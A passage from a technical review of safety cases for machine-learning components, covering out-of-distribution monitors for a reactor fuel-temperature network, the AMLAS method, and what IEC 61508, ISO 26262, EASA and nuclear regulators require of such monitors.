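Engineers could test the monitor on thousands more simulated accidents, or they could give the separate shutdown system a larger role in the argument. If assessors put the chance that this simple system has a dangerous design flaw at 1 in 100, the Littlewood and Rushby bound gives

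0.12 × 0.01 = 0.0012 failures a year

They must also add failures from causes that affect both systems. If a shared flow meter gives both a wrong reading once in 200 years, it adds 0.005 failures a year, bringing the total to 0.0062 a year, or about one failure in 160 years. The case now meets its target, but the flow meter accounts for four fifths of the risk, so a second meter would help more than a better monitor.

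### Adelard's criticism and the York review

The doubt about shared data applies to most monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. Adelard argues that a monitor for out-of-distribution (OOD) data would itself be driven by the training data and so face many of the same assurance problems as the model. The same applies to most monitors that read the model's internal state. Adelard also says that a confidence value is "at best an approximation" and that engineers should not treat it as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. By that rule, engineers could use DARE's score only to accept or reject readings.

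Adelard concludes that monitors "should not be heavily relied upon to detect out-of-distribution errors". It recommends making the models more robust and using the hazard analysis to explore what would happen if they failed on such inputs.

Adelard's claim that all OOD methods assume the training data have the same distribution as the data in service is too broad. LADDR, the simpler predecessor of DARE, only needs one training example close to the new reading, so it does not matter whether such readings made up 1 or 50 per cent of the training data. But the example must have the right fuel temperature, and Adelard's objection stands on this point.

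A comparison of 20 detection methods, cited by Hodge and colleagues, supports Adelard's concern. Training the methods on image collections with unreliable labels made detection clearly worse, in ways that were hard to predict. Many methods could not separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model had misclassified.

Hodge and colleagues, at the University of York, nevertheless consider OOD detection vital to the safety of autonomous systems. Their review describes a use for it at each stage of a system's life:

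- When writing the specification, engineers set a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".
- When collecting data, they use detectors to find gaps and suspicious labels.
- When training and verifying the model, they look for parts of the ODD that it has not learned well, and can make the results a condition for release.
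- In service, the detector can trigger a fallback or reveal a gradual change in the data.

Much of this is consistent with Adelard's advice. Before the fuel-temperature network goes into service, engineers could run its monitor on simulations of every accident in the hazard analysis. If the monitor rejects most readings from one accident, the training data have a gap, and the engineers can either fill it or exclude those conditions from the ODD. A monitor that misses some gaps is still useful at this stage because nobody's safety depends on its output yet.

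Hodge and colleagues share some of Adelard's caution. They criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, and note that most studies examine how unfamiliar data affect the learned component but not how those effects spread through the rest of the system. They want several kinds of monitoring during operation, not just OOD detection.

The two sources disagree mainly over what to do when nobody can list the conditions in advance. Hodge and colleagues write mostly about vehicles and robots in open surroundings, where unfamiliar situations are unavoidable and a detector may be the only warning that the system has left its ODD. Adelard writes about nuclear sites, where engineers can narrow the permitted conditions, add conventional protection or decide not to use the component. Adelard's position is the better basis for the fuel-temperature network's safety argument,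 because a conventional shutdown system is available. A delivery robot on a busy street has no equivalent for many hazards, so its safety case may have to rely on OOD detection more than Adelard prefers.

The two also differ over retraining. In the York approach, a detected shift in the data can lead engineers to retrain the model and its detector and update the safety case. Adelard expects complete revalidation after such a change, and suggests that upkeep may be feasible only for systems that rarely need retraining.

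### AMLAS

Engineers who wait until a model is finished before they write its safety case may find that they never collected the evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present a method called AMLAS that builds the argument alongside the model. Paterson also worked on the York review. AMLAS has six stages, each with a template for part of the argument:

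1. Describe the component, its surroundings and the safety requirements that the wider system places on it.
2. Translate these into measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness.
3. Collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep a separate set for verification.
4. Train and compare models, and record the reasons for each choice.
5. Have the chosen model verified independently of its developers, by testing and, where possible, by proof.
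6. Install the model, test it with the rest of the system and monitor whether the assumptions behind it still hold.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that must recognise stop signs. The first stage requires the model to detect a sign in at least 95 per cent of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, to report non-existent signs in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The second stage replaces these with a minimum of 0.90 on a standard score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. Two models with the same score can miss different numbers of signs, so engineers have to show that 0.90 is high enough to meet all three original requirements. Translating the requirements is simpler for the fuel-temperature network because both the hazard and the network's error are measured in degrees.

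Requirements for a monitor can come from several stages. The first stage describes the surroundings, which gives the limits that an ODD monitor must check. The second stage lists conditions that could affect the model, such as rain, glare and damaged signs. Verification can then supply a threshold. In an illustrative result for the stop-sign model, the score falls below 0.90 when the fog level exceeds 0.5. If the car will never meet fog that thick, the model meets the requirement as it is. Otherwise, the car needs a monitor that rejects images before the fog reaches that level.

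AMLAS deals with monitors explicitly only in its last stage. There, engineers log their assumptions about the sensors, hardware, software libraries and inputs in deployment, and monitors check for departures from them. Hodge and colleagues advise specifying the detector at the start, which is better because the monitor's error rates and response time affect the choice of fallback and the design of the whole system.

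The template for the last stage also omits evidence that a monitor works. It calls for a validation report on the hardware and test results for the installed model, but lists only the log of assumptions to support the claim that engineers will manage any broken assumption. The log can show what a monitor should check, but engineers have to add the monitor's miss rate, false-alarm rate and latency to show whether it works. Paterson and colleagues list the development of such monitoring among the open questions.

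Online monitoring has been described as comparing a model's performance in service with its safety requirements. That comparison is impossible for the fuel-temperature network because no sensor provides a correct value to check its output against.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains a complete AMLAS safety case for a component that recognises pedestrians and helps a car brake in an emergency. The safety case has 34 items, from the system description to the test results. It covers a demonstrator that runs only in simulation and that its developers say must never be used in a real vehicle. The example shows that the method can be followed from start to finish, but provides no evidence about how well the resulting argument predicts safety on a road.

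AMLAS covers the learned component, and Paterson and colleagues say that engineers must combine it with guidance on the whole system. In the reactor's safety case, AMLAS could support the claim that the network's estimates are usually within 10 °C in the tested conditions. The case would still need separate arguments for the fallback and the shutdown system.

### When the model, a sensor or the plant changes

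A safety case applies to a particular version of the system. Adelard notes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect a model, so a small change to training calls for a full set of new tests. New errors may also require changes to the hazard analysis. Engineers have to keep records of the data, the training program and the finished model to know exactly which version they tested. A model that continues to learn in service would change faster than they could test it, and Adelard would limit such models to uses where the system can tolerate any future behaviour.

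Retraining the fuel-temperature network also affects its monitor. If the new training data include more severe pump failures, engineers will want to add those examples to LADDR so that it accepts similar readings. They then have to measure LADDR's miss rate on the new network's errors. The evidence for the shutdown system remains valid as long as that system has not changed, which is a practical reason to keep it separate.

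If engineers retrain the network every year, no version will run long enough for a trial like the one in the earlier example. That trial took three years at one plant to show that a monitor raises no more than one false alarm a year. Engineers can instead record the plant's readings and replay them through each new version, since a monitor without authority would not have changed those readings. The replay does not test the new version's timing on the plant's computer, and it loses its value if the plant changes.

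Replacing a sensor can undermine the argument even if the software is unchanged. Suppose the old plenum thermometer lags 2 seconds behind the true temperature and the new one lags 6 seconds. If the sodium warms steadily by 1 °C per second, the new thermometer soon reads 4 °C lower than the old one would have. With the widths used in its published tests, DARE can accept a reading about 4 °C away from the nearest training examples, so it might accept the late reading and let through an estimate that is too low. Calibration at a constant temperature would not reveal the difference. The log of assumptions should therefore include the sensor's response time, and engineers should repeat the simulations with the new sensor's value before installing it.

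A change in how a plant operates can also raise a network's error rate without producing any unfamiliar readings. Adelard says that a model's ODD has to include both the limits of the inputs and how often different inputs occur. Suppose a network is wrong on 0.1 per cent of readings at high flow and 2 per cent at low flow. If low flow accounts for 5 per cent of readings, the overall error rate is about 0.2 per cent. If a new operating schedule raises that share to 25 per cent, the error rate rises to almost 0.6 per cent. The network has not changed and the monitor has no unfamiliar readings to reject, but the failure rate in the safety case is now about a third of the actual rate. Engineers can detect this by comparing the mix of readings each month with the mix assumed in the safety case.

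Some changes reveal a hazard that the original analysis left out. Paterson and colleagues describe an AMLAS safety case for a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Clinical use revealed a new kind of error, in which the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A check on the yes-or-no diagnosis would have counted this as a success. The original safety requirements did not cover this error, so the engineers had to return to the hazard analysis.

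## What do regulators and standards ask for?

A regulator reviewing the safety case for the fuel-temperature network has few rules written for learned components. The binding rules that cover its input monitor apply to safety equipment in general, while most texts about machine learning in aircraft and nuclear plants are guidance, proposals or research. These texts differ most on how far a trustworthy monitor can make up for a model that nobody can fully verify.

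### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It is voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires it. It assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) to each safety function, which includes everything from the sensor to the actuator that works to prevent a particular hazard. The permitted failure rate depends on the level and on how often the function has to act:

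| Level | Failures per demand, if the function acts at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if it acts more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the monitor and fallback are the safety function for the fuel-temperature network. With ten dangerous estimates a year, as in the earlier example, the hourly limits apply. The published tests of DARE support at best a limit of 0.12 misses a year, which is

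0.12 / 8,760 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour

That is slightly too many even for SIL 1. A separate shutdown system would need to act only after a miss, about once in eight years, so the limits per demand apply to it. To keep harm below once in 100 years, it must fail on no more than 1 in 12 demands. If a flow meter it shares with the monitor uses up half of that allowance, the limit for the rest of the system is 1 in 24. Both figures are within SIL 1, which is a realistic target for a simple conventional system.

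A level also brings requirements for how engineers specify, write and test the software, because they cannot measure its rate of design errors the way they measure a valve's failure rate. If the monitor and the model share a computer, engineers have to develop all the software on it to the monitor's level, unless they can show that the model's software cannot interfere with the monitor's memory or timing. The virtual machines that Nesti and colleagues used for the pendulum and rover are one way to prevent such interference.

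Designers would normally leave a neural network outside the safety function and treat it as ordinary control equipment, which needs no integrity level. The safety function must then be independent of the network. Designers may not claim a dangerous failure rate for the network below one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however well it did in tests. Under IEC 61508, a monitor can therefore remove most requirements from the model, but the monitor and fallback must then meet them.

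A monitor that itself learns from data is harder to justify. IEC 61508-3:2010, the standard's part on software, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, so an autoencoder that triggers a fallback would probably meet objections at those levels.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses learned components in more detail, but it is a technical report and contains no requirements. It divides AI into three groups: AI that carries out a safety function, AI that can affect one indirectly, and AI that cannot affect one because of separation and limits on its behaviour. The fuel-temperature network would belong to the second group, because its errors determine how often the shutdown system has to act. A 2024 draft from BIS, the Indian standards body, appears to follow the report's structure, with clauses on changes in the environment and on malicious inputs. The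 follow-up project to the ISO/IEC report, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, a type of document that can set requirements.

Germany's DIN has also published a specification on this kind of monitoring, *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025). It covers only unintentional losses of performance, so engineers need other methods to protect against attacks.

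### Splitting a requirement in a car

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which has its own integrity levels from A to D, with D the strictest. It lets designers split a strict requirement between two independent parts. If an emergency braking function has a level D requirement, they can assign level D to a conventional monitor and develop the learned detector under ordinary quality management, or assign level B to both.

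The split depends on the two parts being independent, so engineers have to show that no single fault can defeat both. For example, a fault in a camera that feeds both the detector and the monitor could do so.

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A detector that runs exactly as built but fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448 deals with such weaknesses, and a level D monitor does not remove the need to look for them.

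ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies both standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. Its clauses include safety analysis, data and measures during operation (exida, 2025). The specification requires developers to identify weaknesses in their data, but exida, a safety consultancy, warns that it can be unclear how to meet the specification's requirements. exida advises developers to find the factors that most affect the model's behaviour and use the model only where those factors are within the range of the training data. An input monitor could enforce this for any factor that the car can measure, such as light level or speed.

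### Aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has given the most specific instructions for input monitors in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance, but EASA can apply parts of it to a particular aircraft project. According to its 2023 roadmap, EASA already does so through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules do not adequately cover.

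The paper sets numbered objectives for applicants. Four of them deal directly with monitoring:

- **EXP-05:** the system can check that its inputs are inside the operational design domain (ODD), "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution".
- **EXP-06:** it can check that the outputs are within the specified performance limits.
- **EXP-07:** it can check that the model's confidence in its output is high enough.
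- **EXP-08:** it records the results of these checks.

The wording of EXP-05 calls for two kinds of check. The first needs only one reading, for example to show that an aircraft is above its permitted altitude. The second needs many readings, because it looks for a change in a distribution, such as that of the aircraft's altitudes. The drone monitor flown by the German Aerospace Center does the first kind of check, with limits on altitude, speed and camera angle. EASA gives input drift as an example of what developers should look for in recorded flight data, so part of the second check can happen after the flight.

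EXP-07 relies on a confidence value, which a separate objective requires the system to calculate. Adelard's warning against using such values as probabilities applies to this value.

The recorded data must show when each deviation from expected behaviour happened, how severe it was, and which inputs and outputs came before it. These data would also help engineers measure a monitor's false alarms in service. The concept paper gives no permitted miss rate or false-alarm rate, and applicants have to set their own target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers developers a way to define the ODD, because EASA gives no further guidance on this.

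EASA allows applicants to use an extra layer of protection to reduce the remaining risk when they cannot fully meet the objectives for explaining the model or assuring how it learned. EASA's example is a monitor on the model's output that disables the learned system and switches to a traditional backup. The safety assessment may require this layer to be independent of the model. The layer cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment itself.

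However, a monitor cannot lower the model's assurance level. Aviation uses development assurance levels from A, for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for parts with no effect on safety. Normally, a part's level can be reduced when independent parts protect against the same failure. For example, a conventional controller might go from level A to level C if an independent monitor is at level A. In Issue 02, EASA rules out such reductions for learned components and initially will not accept any that contain parts at level A or B. If analysts put the German drone's person detector at level B, EASA would not accept it, however good its monitor was. The agency plans to revisit the limit when it has more experience.

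EASA has since moved towards binding rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications in response to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act is law, but these requirements reach aircraft through EASA's own rules. One requirement is robustness, which developers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans, so a monitor with a fallback fits the Act's approach. *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, describes EASA's proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology.

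AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, with a second proposal planned for 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal. The agency also wrote that AI cannot lower safety expectations. It suggested that a software tool that an aviation organisation uses may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs. An input monitor would not qualify a tool for this exemption, because it does not verify the output.

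In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present. Those operations would no longer have a human pilot as the fallback.

Two industry standards may help applicants show that they meet such rules. The American and European standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly developing ED-324/ARP6983 for learned components. In August 2025, they said the standard was needed because engineers cannot trace a machine's detailed design back to the functions it should perform (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). They planned to publish use cases in the second quarter of 2026. EASA expects to draw on their work, but an applicant can rely on the standard only once an aviation authority accepts it.

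The other standard, ASTM F3269, is a published voluntary practice for runtime assurance. The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft in general. The design it describes is close to the Simplex architecture. Engineers concentrate their assurance work on the monitor, switch and recovery function, so the complex function can have a lower level of assurance than the hazard would otherwise require. EASA's concept paper rules out this kind of reduction for learned components, so a developer who follows ASTM F3269 could still fail to satisfy EASA.

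### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have written more about what should surround the model than about how a monitor should judge inputs. The main joint text is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). The regulators state that it is neither requirements nor guidance. If one of them accepts a use of AI, the others may still reject it.

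The regulators write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Nobody can therefore show that a network meets a numerical integrity target, so the system's integrity may have to come from its architecture. The regulators suggest using conventional systems to limit the AI's inputs and outputs. If every permitted output is safe, an unexpected failure of the AI may have no harmful consequences. Otherwise, a sufficiently reliable separate system may have to manage those consequences. Under these principles, other equipment can reduce the reliance on the model, but the regulators do not say how much credit to give a monitor.

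The three regulators also group uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without human involvement. In the most demanding group, a failure could significantly affect safety, and there may be no time to verify the output before the system acts. The fuel-temperature network would belong in this group if it set the pump speed itself. If it only advised operators, they would have more time to check its estimate but still no direct way to do so.

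The regulators are also concerned about false alarms. They describe an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which makes the reactor's protection system act more often. A monitor that shut the reactor down at every unfamiliar reading would have the same effect.

For a system in a control room, the regulators expect operators to start from existing standards, find where these do not fit and deal with the gaps. The standards they list include IEC 61508, its nuclear counterpart IEC 61513, and IEC 61226, which ranks functions by their importance to safety. A monitor would rank lower if an independent shutdown system could prevent the accident without it.

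US regulations make IEEE 603 binding for reactor protection systems. The standard requires these systems to keep working after any single failure. If one fault, such as the failure of a flow meter shared by control and protection, could cause a dangerous control action and also disable the protection against it, designers must provide other protection that the fault does not affect.

The American regulator, the NRC, has also looked for places where its rules do not fit AI. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that a contractor found potential gaps in 71 of the NRC's regulatory guides. The gaps fall into eight categories, one of which is periodic testing, monitoring and surveillance. The contractor recommended guidance on fail-safe design and detection in safety systems and on tests that cover rare events, both of which would apply to an input monitor.

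As of September 2025, the NRC's working group had not written that guidance. It preferred staff reports and guides to new regulations, and advised each technical area to choose the form that suited it. It also judged that the NRC should not simply rely on existing AI standards, which do not readily address the gaps. American plants therefore have no AI-specific guidance on how much a monitor can reduce the demands on a model.

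The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has organised RegLab, an international exercise in which regulators and companies examine an AI application together before anyone seeks approval for it. The agency is not a licensing authority, so its findings do not bind national regulators.

Britain ran a similar exercise from September 2025 to March 2026. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the results, which ONR says are not a formal regulatory position. The project examined two kinds of use for AI that analyses images, but not reactor control.

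In one use, a model inspects X-ray images of welds. A human radiographer reviews every image with a serious reported defect but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is a 90 per cent chance of detecting such a defect, with 95 per cent confidence. A model could meet this target by finding 29 defects in a row, since

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

which is below 5 per cent. That is a much easier test than the 3,000 faults needed to support a miss rate of one in 1,000. Even so, serious defects are rare in high-quality welds, and developers may need artificial examples.

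The other use is the handling of nuclear waste. A model would pick out particular items from mixed waste, and a conventional detector would then measure their gamma radiation. The model detects about 80 per cent of the items, while the present manual process sends none to the wrong place. As described, the gamma check covers only the items the model picks out, so it can correct a false identification, but something else has to catch the items the model misses.

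The participants found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with British rules. British nuclear law sets goals and leaves the method to the plant's operator, who must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A monitor can therefore count towards that argument, along with other protection, if the operator can justify it. ONR notes that some proposals relied less on the model because later steps in the work would catch some of its errors.

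ONR considers monitoring during operation even more important for AI than for other components, because AI depends so heavily on data. It wants a way to judge which changes matter, since not every change requires complete revalidation. This position is more flexible than Adelard's on retraining. For example, changing the fuel temperature display might require few new tests, while a new plenum thermometer could affect both the network and its monitor.

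The regulator also suggests strict controls during early operation, some of which operators may relax once experience shows they are unnecessary. For a monitor, this could mean starting with narrow limits and widening them as evidence accumulates. ONR now sees signs that a suitable architecture may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

### The same monitor under each regime

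Suppose engineers place a DARE-style distance check beside a learned estimator in a reactor, an aircraft and a car. It runs on its own computer and hands over to a conventional controller. The texts would treat it as follows:

| Text | Status | What it would ask of the monitor | Could the monitor reduce the demands on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary standard | An integrity level based on the hazard, and independence from the model | Yes, if the model stays outside the safety function |
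| ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary standard and specification | Up to the full level of the original requirement, with no shared cause of failure | Yes for malfunctions, but not for poor recognition |
| EASA's concept paper | Guidance | Checks on the range and distribution of inputs, with recorded results | For some gaps in assurance, but not for the assurance level |
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary practice | A trusted monitor, switch and recovery function | Yes |
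| British nuclear law | Binding goals | Evidence that its contribution helps make the risk ALARP | Yes, if the operator can justify it |
| American nuclear rules | Binding, but not specific to AI | Independence and tolerance of single failures, if it is part of the protection system | No AI-specific answer yet |

DARE could have trouble meeting the independence requirements in any of these texts, because its stored examples come from the same data as the model. Searching for the nearest examples is also a simple form of machine learning, so EASA might apply its limits on learned components to the monitor too. Engineers could avoid both problems by basing the safety claim on a separate, simple check with its own sensors, as they would when using the Littlewood and Rushby bound.
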